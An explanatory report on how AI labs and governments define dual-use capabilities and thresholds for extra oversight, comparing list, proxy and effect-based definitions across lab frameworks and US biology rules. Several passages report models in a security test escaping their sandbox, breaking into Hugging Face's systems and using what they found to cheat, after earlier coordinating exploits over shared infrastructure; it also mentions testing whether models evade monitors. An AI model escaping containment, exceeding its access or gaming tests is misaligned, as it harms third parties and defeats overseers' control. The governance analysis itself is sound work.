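# How AI labs define dual-use capabilities internally, and what triggers extra oversight

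## What "dual-use" means and which lab documents define it

A dual-use capability is something an AI model can do that has valuable uses but could also contribute to serious harm. For example, a model that finds security flaws in software is as useful to people who want to break into the software as it is to those who repair it. The companies that train the most advanced models (labs) have written rules for which dual-use capabilities to watch, how strong a capability must be before extra precautions are required, and whose approval staff then need. The first of these rules date from September 2023, though the term "dual-use" is much older.

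### From export licences to AI models

"Dual-use" began as a term in export control, the body of law that restricts what companies may sell abroad. There it covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, especially anything that helps someone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. *Double-edged tech*, a briefing from about 2024 by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, takes this definition from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement that 42 countries recognise. The European Union has its own version in Regulation 2021/821. Regulators list the controlled products, and exporters need a licence for anything on the list.

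"Dual-use" took on a broader meaning in life-science research. The Centre for Future Generations notes that US rules on pathogen work use the term for research that might affect public health, crops, animals, the environment or national security. The research doesn't need a military application to qualify, and the rules cover experiments and findings rather than physical goods.

In AI, "dual-use" has kept its looser sense. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, referred to "dual-use foundation models" and described abilities such models might develop, including helping with biological weapons, exploiting software flaws, deception and self-replication. The EU's AI Act does not apply the term to models. Export lists are little help either, because the Wassenaar and EU rules exclude software that is generally available to the public, and a general-purpose model has no single use that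 would put it on a list. A lab therefore has to decide for itself which of its model's abilities are dual-use.

Genome design is a biological example of dual use. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a 2026 project in which researchers had AI models propose thousands of genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that kill bacteria. The researchers synthesised and tested nearly 300 of them and got 16 working viruses. Bacteriophages could make valuable medicines, but the ability to write working viral genomes would be dangerous in a weapons programme. The project is weak evidence about what a malicious beginner could do, because it required expert researchers, specially tuned models and extensive laboratory screening.

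In cybersecurity, beneficial and harmful uses are more closely related because both can rely on the same skill, finding previously unknown software flaws. AI systems in a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, found 18 such flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that models in an internal security test had exploited a previously unknown flaw to get out of their isolated environment and reach the internet. They broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

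### Capability, use, risk and safeguard

The Hugging Face incident shows the differences between capability, use, risk and safeguards, which people often confuse. The *capability* was the models' ability to find and exploit flaws. The *use* was cheating; nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. The *risk* was the likelihood and size of the harm, which depended on what the models could reach and what restricted them. A *safeguard* is anything that lowers that likelihood, such as a sealed test environment, limits on access, or training a model to refuse. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the safeguards for these tests to measure the cyber risk fully. With every safeguard switched on, the models would have had the same capability but posed less risk.

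This matters as soon as a lab starts testing, because a model that refuses to help with an attack may still be able to. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff first assess "inherent" risk, ignoring safeguards, and then the residual risk with safeguards included. If a lab skipped the first step and reviewed only models that still looked risky with safeguards in place, a team confident in its safeguards could conclude that it didn't need a review, even though checking those safeguards is a large part of the review's purpose.

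Not all published rules separate capability from use. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) from Anthropic, the lab behind the Claude models, has a column headed "Capability or usage threshold". One entry covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, which depends partly on where a model is deployed. Including deployment is defensible because sabotage takes opportunity as well as skill, but it means a model can cross the threshold without becoming more capable if it is deployed in a new role.

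### From an impressive skill to a formal finding

Labs use a *threat model* to describe how a capability could lead to harm, including who acts, with what help, and with what result. For example, a person with basic scientific training might use a model's advice to make a known pathogen and then release it. CSIS compares this path to a ladder. A state laboratory starts high up, a lone amateur starts near the bottom, and the model supplies some of the missing rungs but usually not all of them. It might give advice on enriching uranium, for instance, but the user would still need centrifuges.

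*Uplift* is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with a stated baseline of other tools. An uplift figure means little without a description of the person, the task and the baseline. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts using an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In another, 153 participants worked in a real laboratory, and access to mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed a multi-stage task. The results are compatible because writing a protocol and carrying it out are different tasks. A lab that cited only the first study would overstate how much its model helps an amateur, but citing only the second might lead it to miss an early warning.

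A *capability threshold* is a stated level of ability at which extra safeguards or review are required. OpenAI defines its thresholds by what a model could help someone do or could do alone. A *determination* is the formal finding that a model has or has not crossed a threshold. It draws on test scores but isn't based on them alone. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and judges the evidence as a whole, including whether the tests were sound.

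Weeks can pass between a worrying score and a formal determination that a model has crossed a threshold. On 10 August 2026, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached "Critical", the higher of its two cybersecurity thresholds. OpenAI said this was not a final determination, but it paused any work on Astra that did not meet tighter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the threshold, making it the first the company had designated at that level. Staff therefore had to act for at least three weeks without an official determination. The 2025 framework allows for this, since work on safeguards starts once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, with or without a formal finding.

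### The labs' charters

"Charter" is a general term for any standing document in which a lab sets its own rules on risky capabilities. Labs usually call these documents policies or frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the twelve that had been published at the time. None has "charter" in its title, and nine contain capability thresholds.

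Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy sets out capability thresholds, the protections Anthropic plans at each, and a requirement to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that, under earlier versions, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, of February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to do alone. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of the changes. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, was the fifth version in under five months.

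OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The second version, dated 15 April 2025, sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds in three areas called Tracked Categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that a rewrite was in progress, two weeks before it designated Astra. The 2025 version therefore explains how OpenAI handled most of the cases to date, but it is a poor guide to what OpenAI will require next.

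OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, is narrower. It shows regulators how OpenAI's practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. (Microsoft has a document of the same name.) OpenAI (2026) said when announcing it that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation, including for internal practices that go beyond the law. The two documents cover different risks, so a reader needs both to get the full list. OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, on the ground that it did not fit that document's definition of severe harm, but the newer document includes "harmful manipulation" among its risks.

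Google DeepMind first published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The latest version it listed in late July 2026 was 3.1, dated 17 April. The framework's main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The April update added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. OpenAI also uses the term "tracked", but for a whole subject area rather than a lower tier within one.

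| Charter | First published | Version and date | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | 3.4, July 2026 | Capability or usage threshold |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | 2, April 2025; rewrite announced August 2026 | Tracked Category; High and Critical thresholds |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | May 2026 | Systemic risk |
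| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | 3.1, April 2026 | Critical and Tracked Capability Levels |

The labs' frameworks mostly describe thresholds, levels and categories. They don't define "dual-use capability", but the idea is present. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework introduces each Tracked Category with a sentence that gives both its benefit and its danger. For example, biological capabilities can unlock cures but can also lower the barriers to making weapons. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's post accompanying the 2025 version, calls the Tracked Categories "dual-use categories".

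### How much of this is public

Outsiders can read the thresholds but can see much less of how labs apply them, including the forms staff fill in, who sits in the meeting, and what happened the last time somebody objected. The governance section of Google DeepMind's framework is one short paragraph. Elsewhere, the framework lets "the appropriate governance function" accept a risk, but the lab does not identify that function. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, welcomes the new lower tier but calls the governance section thin and the reliance on internal judgement heavy.

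Anthropic redacts its published Risk Reports for legal, commercial, safety and privacy reasons, but promises to acknowledge each redaction and to show the full text to at least 200 employees. OpenAI also reserves the right to redact or summarise what it releases. It describes some of its working practices in blog posts. For example, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

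Even the public part takes work to interpret. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applied 65 weighted criteria to twelve companies' frameworks to determine what each one commits its company to do. These commitments matter more now that there is legislation on them. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers how they define and assess their thresholds.

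### Why a lab needs it in writing

Legal duty aside, labs have a practical reason to write the definition down, because without one, whether a project gets reviewed depends on who happens to notice it. One engineer who sees a jump in a model's virology scores might ask a colleague in biosecurity, while another might be pleased and carry on, and neither would be breaking a rule.

A written rule also makes lapses visible, because people can check conduct against it. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out what the model could do. Anthropic was assessing itself when it judged the danger minimal in each case. The review also found ambiguous wording, which Anthropic fixed in the next version.

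A written rule may not cover the event that matters. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, models in training were accidentally given impossible tasks and used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat. OpenAI found out because the activity caused an outage. It patched the immediate flaws and resumed training, and within days the models had rebuilt the channel they later used in the break-in. This is only one timeline, and a fuller account may change it. OpenAI had a detailed charter throughout, but the charter centres on deployments and covers models still in development only where the lab's forecasts and threat models justify it, so it did not clearly cover an odd outage during a training run.

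## Three ways to write the definition

Whether a charter covers an event like that outage depends largely on how it defines a risky capability. A definition *by list* names subjects, agents or experiments, and anything on the list counts. A definition *by proxy* uses something easy to measure, such as the computing power used in training or the score on a standard test (a benchmark), and counts every model above a set figure. A definition *by effect* describes what a given person could do with the model. Most real rules mix these forms, which fail in different ways.

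### Lists of agents and experiments

Biologists have worked with lists the longest. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) set out which federally funded experiments needed extra review. Even this standard example of a list includes an effect clause, as the last of three conditions that together put a project in Category 1. First, the project had to involve a listed pathogen or toxin. Second, experts had to expect at least one of nine listed outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, resist treatment or escape standard diagnostic tests. Third, somebody had to be able to misapply the results, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security.

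The policy drew its agents from older lists. It covered the pathogens and toxins whose possession the US already regulates, everything in the highest of the National Institutes of Health's risk groups, and most of the group below it, with exceptions that included HIV and the tuberculosis bacterium. If nobody had classified a new or engineered agent, the institution had to work out what level of laboratory containment it needed, and the policy covered the agent if it needed one of the top two levels.

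Anyone who knows the experiment can apply most of this. Virginia Tech's *Research Categories applicable to the U.S. Government Policy for Oversight* turns it into a checklist with agents under A and outcomes under B, and a researcher with an entry under both must notify the funder. The one uncertain term is "reasonably anticipated", which the policy defines as an outcome that people with relevant expertise would generally expect with a non-trivial likelihood. They don't need to be confident it will happen, but an outcome they consider technically possible but highly unlikely doesn't count.

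The procedure divided the work according to how much judgement it took. The lead researcher compared the project with the listed agents and outcomes and flagged any match in the funding proposal. If the agency was interested in funding the work, the researcher's institution convened a review body of at least five people, none of whom was involved in the project or had a financial interest in it. That body checked the researcher's assessment and decided whether the effect clause applied. It had 30 days from its review to notify the agency, which verified the finding and could overrule a "no". For work within scope, the institution weighed risks against benefits and drafted a plan to reduce the risks, and the experiments could not start until the agency approved the plan. A researcher who encountered a listed outcome during a project had to stop and report it.

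The institution therefore made the first formal decision, and the funder made the final one. An AI lab that copies only the institution's part of this procedure leaves out the funder's outside check.

Lists miss whatever their drafters didn't think to name. The 2024 policy partly addressed this with Category 2, which had no list of agents. It covered work expected to produce or use enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential, whatever organism the researchers started from. Neither category covered computational work. The policy encouraged but didn't require institutions to review AI models that could directly enable the design of such pathogens.

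The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had already prepared to comply. On 5 May, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), also known as Executive Order 14292, directed the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), on 7 May the National Institutes of Health withdrew its notice on how to implement the policy.

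The replacement, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came more than ten months late, on 20 July 2026. It describes itself as a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach. It drops the list of agents but keeps a list of seven outcomes, close to the earlier nine, which applies to any biological agent if the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences". Federal agencies may not fund research that meets this definition, and a single independent federal body reviews projects that might meet it. The policy still does not prohibit purely computational design unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government lists as a concern. Agencies have 180 days, until January 2027, to issue their guidance, so there is no record yet of how well the new definition works.

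### A list of capabilities

A list doesn't have to name pathogens. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, propose a list of things that a model might be able to do. They are writing about models trained on biological data such as genetic or protein sequences, which differ from chatbots in what goes in and what comes out. More than 100 people, many of them academic developers of such models, had promised to test for dangerous capabilities before release, but the pledge didn't define which capabilities those were. (Two of the paper's co-authors had signed it.)

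Pannu and colleagues started with the categories of risky research that scientists and US officials had already identified, including those in the 2024 policy, and asked what AI capability might correspond to each. For research that helps a virus evade immunity, for example, the corresponding capability is generating viral variants that evade it. They considered this the only capability on their list that anyone had fully realised and validated. Researchers had explored another, designing more toxic molecules, only on computers. Pannu and colleagues describe the list as illustrative.

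They then ranked the capabilities by the size of the possible harm. Capabilities that could enable, speed up or simplify making something transmissible come first, because an outbreak can keep growing after its release, whereas a toxin harms only the people it reaches. They justify this departure from ordinary laboratory safety, which gives most of its attention to small and frequent accidents, by noting that testing takes effort and nobody can test a model for every possible biological mishap.

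An earlier version of the paper, *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), started instead from the technical barriers to biological misuse that a 2018 National Academies report had identified, and matched each with AI developments that might lower it. One barrier was the difficulty of engineering complex viral traits. Another was the practical skill needed to produce a virus from synthetic genetic material, where a language model might help with troubleshooting. A lab could use this method in other fields by listing what stops people from causing a given harm today, then watching for models that remove one of those obstacles.

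The argument for naming capabilities is that engineers now move parts between organisms, so a reviewer can infer less about the danger from an organism's name than before. Pannu and colleagues add that pathogen lists can give false reassurance about anything not on them. They accept that lists are clear and easy to follow, and that they still work for controlling access to whole organisms. The drawback of naming capabilities is that somebody has to test a model to find out what it can do, instead of looking up a pathogen's name.

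### Compute and other proxies

Governments often have to set rules for models they cannot examine, which makes an easily measured quantity attractive. The best-known attempt is the "dual-use foundation model" in the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), or Executive Order 14110. A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many purposes. The order's definition had several clauses, and a model had to satisfy all of the first five:

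- Its developers trained it on broad data, which arguably excludes a model that has seen nothing but protein sequences.
- It generally used self-supervision, meaning that it learned by predicting parts of its training data, without human labels.
- It had at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.
- It was applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performed at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety, or somebody could easily modify it to do so. The order gave three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception.
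- Safeguards made no difference. A model met the definition even if its developer had added protections to stop users from reaching the dangerous capabilities.

The last two clauses were well drafted. "Easily modified" covered a model that becomes dangerous after a little extra training, and the clause on safeguards kept capability separate from residual risk, as labs now try to do in their own testing. But these clauses applied only to models that met the size requirement, so a model with five billion parameters fell outside the definition however dangerous it was.

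The order used computing power to decide who had to report to the government. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual arithmetic steps). The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Companies also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of exactly that capacity would take about twelve days at full speed to perform 10^26 operations.

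The order also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, to propose guidance and benchmarks for evaluating harmful capabilities through its new AI Safety Institute. The institute's draft guidance of July 2024, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, advised developers to anticipate how people might misuse a model before building it and to measure that risk before deploying it. The draft therefore relied on threat models and testing rather than the arithmetic used in the reporting rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting duty.

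Compute is a useful proxy because an engineer can estimate it before training starts and read it off the logs afterwards, and two engineers will get roughly the same answer. But it is a poor measure of danger. A company that finds a more efficient way to train can reach the same ability with fewer operations and stay under the threshold. Further training on a small, specialised dataset can add a dangerous skill with very little compute. The threshold also captures large models that are bad at everything the drafters were worried about.

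*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) treats thresholds as simple decision rules that compare a quantity with a fixed value, and notes that other fields depend on them. US banks with at least $250 billion in assets, for example, face closer supervision, although a bank does not suddenly become dangerous at that size. The report compares thresholds based on the developer (such as its size), the resources used to build the model, the model's performance, and its impact, such as how many people use it. It gives little support to general thresholds based on the developer. Among measures of resources, it favors compute, preferably combined with other metrics. Risk evaluation results and observed impact are closer to what policymakers care about but harder to use in practice, partly because impact becomes visible only after release. The report also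 recommends having a way to update the number and to replace the metric if it stops working.

US federal policy has since moved from compute towards test results. Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, called for a classified benchmarking process to decide whether a model's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model". Developers of such models may then volunteer them for a government review lasting up to 30 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order left the term to be defined later, and warns of gaps in coverage if the criteria turn out narrow or big developers decline to take part. A company can't train its model to do well or badly on a classified test it hasn't seen, but it also can't easily work out in advance whether the rule will apply.

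A test score is still a proxy, though a closer one than compute. Pannu and colleagues understood Anthropic's early threshold for biology as a 25% accuracy gain on advanced questions relevant to biological weapons, compared with using Google alone. Anthropic had not published the questions, so outsiders could not judge how much such a gain would help anyone build a weapon.

### What a person could do with it

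An effect clause states the dangerous result directly. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, which Pannu and colleagues quote, put a model at its highest biological and chemical level if the model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, help anyone create a known one, or, once connected to the right equipment, carry out the whole engineering process with no human involved. This wording specifies who is acting, what they achieve and how much of the work the model does, without naming a pathogen or a number of operations.

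This form suits labs because they can test the model directly, while a regulator in 2023 needed a figure that it could check from outside. A general-purpose model also has no subject that a lab could look up on a list, and a new training method can change the model's abilities while barely affecting the compute. With an effect clause, the lab doesn't have to rewrite the rule each time the technology changes.

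The choice of person and task changes what the clause covers. In their 2024 version, Pannu and colleagues object to asking whether a tool helps with "bioweapons planning". They call the question ambiguous, too narrow, and hard to apply to anything other than a language model. They would instead ask whether a model substantially simplifies, accelerates or enables work that could cause a pandemic or comparable damage, regardless of the user's intent. That would cover accidents by well-meaning scientists, which a clause about attackers leaves out. It would also cover a good deal of legitimate vaccine research, so a lab that adopted it would need a process that readily approves good uses.

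The main drawback of an effect clause is that nobody can apply it just by looking something up. Pannu and colleagues discuss two early studies in which people planned mock biological attacks, some with a leading language model from 2023 and some with ordinary search tools. Neither study found a statistically significant improvement with the model, but in one, experts who had access to it scored higher on all five measures of planning. A reviewer applying a clause about "meaningful" help to these results would have to make a judgement, because the higher scores could be due to chance but the study was too small to prove that the model had no effect. A larger trial would help, but it takes time and money, and the lab may have a newer model by the time it ends.

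Testing is harder still for models that design biological material. A computer score doesn't establish that a design works, and most of the genomes tested in the bacteriophage project didn't work. Someone has to build the design in a laboratory to find out, which is hazardous if the design is dangerous. The US government has asked researchers to develop "peaceful proxy" evaluations, in which a model attempts a harmless task that needs the same skill as a dangerous one. These are promising, but someone still has to show that success at the harmless task predicts success at the dangerous one.

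Testing is so central to this form of definition that OpenAI makes measurability one of the five criteria a capability must meet to be tracked. Some companies keep their biosecurity tests secret to avoid helping attackers, so the public can read the definition and the company's verdict but can't see how the company reached it.

The new US biology policy has some of the same problems. Its phrase "significant negative societal consequences" covers both a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses for a farm commodity. Researchers must now attest in writing whether their work meets the definition, and they can lose up to five years of federal funding for a false or missed answer. Under the old policy, they only had to match a project against agents and outcomes, and a committee judged the consequences. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has argued for stricter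 controls, says the policy could be implemented in ways that range from "too permissive to too restrictive" (news report carried by the Society of Environmental Journalists, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objects that the categories are broad enough to impede research the country needs against infectious disease.

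Companies that make DNA to order faced a similar change on 13 October 2026. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) explains that they had previously looked for sequences resembling those on a government list, and from that date had to look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do. The government had promised guidance before the deadline, but with eleven days left it had not issued any. Without instructions for applying an effect clause, each company has to invent its own test.

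### One small model under each rule

Suppose a team trains a model with one billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of protein sequence data, and it turns out to be very good at designing proteins. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which here gives 6 × 10^9 × 5 × 10^11, or 3 × 10^21 operations. That is about a thirtieth of the 2023 order's reporting threshold for biological models and a tiny fraction of its general threshold.

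| Rule | Does it cover the model? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. government policy, 2024 | No | Review of computational work is voluntary |
| U.S. government policy, 2026 | Not the model itself | Applies once a funding proposal includes plans to make a dangerous agent from a design |
| Definition in Executive Order 14110 | No | Too few parameters, and data too narrow |
| Biological reporting figure in the same order | No | 3 × 10^21 is below 10^23 |
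| Cut-off on a protein benchmark | Yes, if the cut-off is low enough | The model scores well |
| Capability list of Pannu and colleagues | Possibly | Depends on whether its skill extends to a capability on the list |
| Effect clause about a novice | Probably not | A novice could not make or use the designs |
| Effect clause about an expert | Possibly | Depends on what testing shows |

A compute threshold would miss this model by a wide margin. The 2023 order set a separate threshold for biology to address this problem, and developers have since built biological models that exceed it. But a small team with good data can stay well below that threshold. Lowering it enough to include this model would also bring in many academic projects, most of them harmless. The benchmark works better because it measures something closer to the skill in question. It would also select models meant for designing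 medicines, which is acceptable if the only consequence is a further test.

The novice clause produces the most misleading result. The protein-design model alone is of little use to somebody without laboratory training, but developers already connect such models to chatbots, so a user can ask for a design in ordinary language and get help with the steps that follow. The clause would cover the danger only if the lab tested the two models together, because separate tests could show that neither gives a novice much help.

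Modifying a model can also undo a reassuring result. Pannu and colleagues describe an academic group that built a genome model whose training data excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the branch of life that includes humans, animals and plants. The group released the model openly, and within a few weeks other scientists had trained it further on a dataset of such viruses. A review of the original release alone would have found a model that had not been trained on the dangerous data. The words "could be easily modified to exhibit" in the 2023 order were meant for this situation and would be worth copying into any effect clause that applies to models whose weights (trained parameters) the public can download.

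### Using a proxy to choose what to test

Because proxies are easy to check and effect clauses are accurate but hard to test, it makes sense to use a proxy to select models for testing and an effect clause to decide the result. For the second step, Pannu and colleagues recommend that developers turn each capability of concern into tests suited to the type of model, and decide in advance which result counts as too dangerous and what action will follow.

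The two stages need different standards. If the proxy wrongly selects a model, the lab runs one unnecessary test, but if it misses a dangerous model, nobody tests that model and even a well-written effect clause is never applied. It is worth testing a model whenever the chance that it would cross the threshold, multiplied by the damage from missing it, is greater than the cost of the test. With invented figures, if a test costs $200,000 and a missed model would do $1 billion of damage, the lab should test any model with more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of crossing. Nobody can estimate such chances precisely, but the damage from a miss is large enough, compared with the cost of a test, to justify a proxy that selects many harmless models.

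Whether a definition joins its clauses with "and" or "or" matters as much as the figures in them. The 2023 order required a model to be both large and dangerous, so it exempted small models even if they were dangerous. A lab would do better to join several proxies with "or". It might test any model above a certain amount of compute, any model that scores above a modest mark on a relevant benchmark, and any model whose training data include sequences from a listed group of viruses. The small protein model would fall below the compute threshold but probably meet the benchmark one. A list works well here because a mistaken entry leads to a test, not a ban.

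The proxies will still miss some dangerous models, because the people who choose them can only work from the dangers they know about. The 2024 biology policy addressed this by requiring institutions to let researchers refer a project for review if they believed it needed one for any reason beyond the listed agents and outcomes. A lab could easily give its engineers the same right.

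## Criteria for choosing which capabilities count

Before a lab can pick a proxy or write an effect clause, it has to decide which capabilities they should cover. People can misuse almost any skill. For example, a model that writes a convincing grant application can also write a convincing scam email. If every such skill needed its own threshold and review, staff would have little time left for the dangerous ones. A charter therefore needs criteria that a capability must meet before the lab watches it closely.

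OpenAI published its filter in April 2025. A capability becomes a Tracked Category, which OpenAI measures for every release that the framework covers, if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

- *Plausible.* OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
- *Measurable.* OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- *Severe.* The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
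- *Net new.* The same kind of attacker could not already cause the harm, at the same scale and cost, with existing tools and no frontier AI (the most advanced models).
- *Instantaneous or irremediable.* People feel the harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

Because the last criterion uses "or", it excludes only harms that are both gradual and fixable, so a slow harm that nobody can reverse still meets it. "Measurable" differs from the other criteria because it depends on how good the available tests are, not on how dangerous the capability is.

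### Biology, persuasion and nuclear weapons

Biology meets the criteria. OpenAI can describe a causal path from a model's advice to an attack, and it has tests for five stages of that path, from the first idea to the release. It estimates that a new biological agent as bad as the worst known ones could kill millions of people, and that society would have few safeguards against it. Measurement is the weakest point, because a model's good answers about laboratory work don't prove that a novice could do the work. Chemical weapons are in the same category, but OpenAI prioritizes the biological tests and uses their results as the indicator for both.

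OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025 over the severity criterion, which counts only deaths, grave injuries and financial losses. A manipulated election might involve none of these. Persuasion would have done reasonably well on some of the other criteria. Researchers already estimate the cost of changing a vote through television advertising or canvassing, so a lab could test whether an AI system does it more cheaply. OpenAI now addresses persuasion by restricting political campaigning and lobbying with its products and by investigating influence operations.

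OpenAI applied its criteria less strictly to AI self-improvement, which became a Tracked Category in the same revision. It called the risk plausible, net new and potentially irremediable because a rapid acceleration in AI progress could have severe consequences that are hard to predict, but it did not estimate deaths or financial losses. The harm is also indirect, since faster research might produce new dangers before anyone is ready to oversee them. That is a good reason to track self-improvement, but OpenAI could have made a similar argument about indirect harm for tracking persuasion.

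OpenAI moved nuclear capability from its tracked list to a second list, called Research Categories, even though few harms are more severe than those from a nuclear weapon. It explained that much of the expertise needed to build a working weapon is secret, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. An attacker would also need fissile material and specialised equipment, which a model can't supply.

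A government can run tests that a company can't. In the Nth Country Experiment, the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in the US asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without access to classified information. An AI lab could learn a lot about uplift from a similar experiment with a model, but it would need the government's help to judge the designs.

### Meta's criteria and Karnofsky's tripwires

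OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's criteria informed its own. Two months earlier, Meta (2025) had published version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework, which used four criteria: plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI's main addition was "measurable", although Meta's definition of "plausible" already required a threat scenario that Meta could simulate. OpenAI also quantified severity, whereas Meta referred only to "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible" effects.

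The current version is Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026). It keeps the four criteria, with a change to the "net new" criterion, and applies them to a longer list. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presents loss of control as a new section, alongside cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Google DeepMind had already lengthened its own list in the third version of its framework (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025).

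Loss of control is an awkward fit for Meta's criteria. Meta treats the failure of a control mechanism, such as the ability to monitor a model while it runs, as the outcome to prevent. It assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually result, without listing the possible catastrophes or saying when they would happen. Its definition covers only situations in which humans cannot feasibly regain control, so the harm is irremediable by definition. Focusing on control mechanisms makes the category testable, since a lab can check whether a model can evade a monitor, but the link from that failure to a catastrophe remains an assumption.

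A different filter comes from Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. A "tripwire" is a capability that would oblige a lab to put strong and possibly expensive protections in place, delaying its work if necessary. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He looks for capabilities that meet five conditions:

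- A plausible threat model connects the capability to a risk for society.
- Reducing the risk could be difficult.
- Without protections, the damage could be very high.
- The description is precise enough to guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in principle.
- The capability might emerge relatively soon.

The second condition is useful, though OpenAI and Meta have no equivalent. If a lab can remove a risk quickly and easily, it should do so as soon as the risk looks even somewhat plausible, because waiting for a model to cross a threshold would only add delay. Thresholds are worthwhile when protections take years to prepare or would hold back valuable uses. Karnofsky's underlying principle is that the expected damage protections prevent should outweigh their downsides, including the delay to those uses.

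Karnofsky keeps persuasion on his list because he considers the damage from systematically manipulating an election plausibly large enough, though he admits it is hard to quantify. His tripwire is a dramatic fall in the cost of changing people's views or actions, which a lab can test for without quantifying the damage.

He is more doubtful about fraud, because early cases might prompt banks to spend more on detection, perhaps using the same kind of AI, before the losses became very large. Meta nevertheless includes large-scale scams among its catastrophic outcomes and describes AI systems that groom victims, run tens of thousands of fake accounts and launder the proceeds. The disagreement is about how quickly defenders can adapt. Meta may be more worried because it runs social networks and messaging services that scammers use. Still, fraud losses build up one victim at a time and banks can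 partly prevent them, which is hard to reconcile with the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion.

### How much harm is enough

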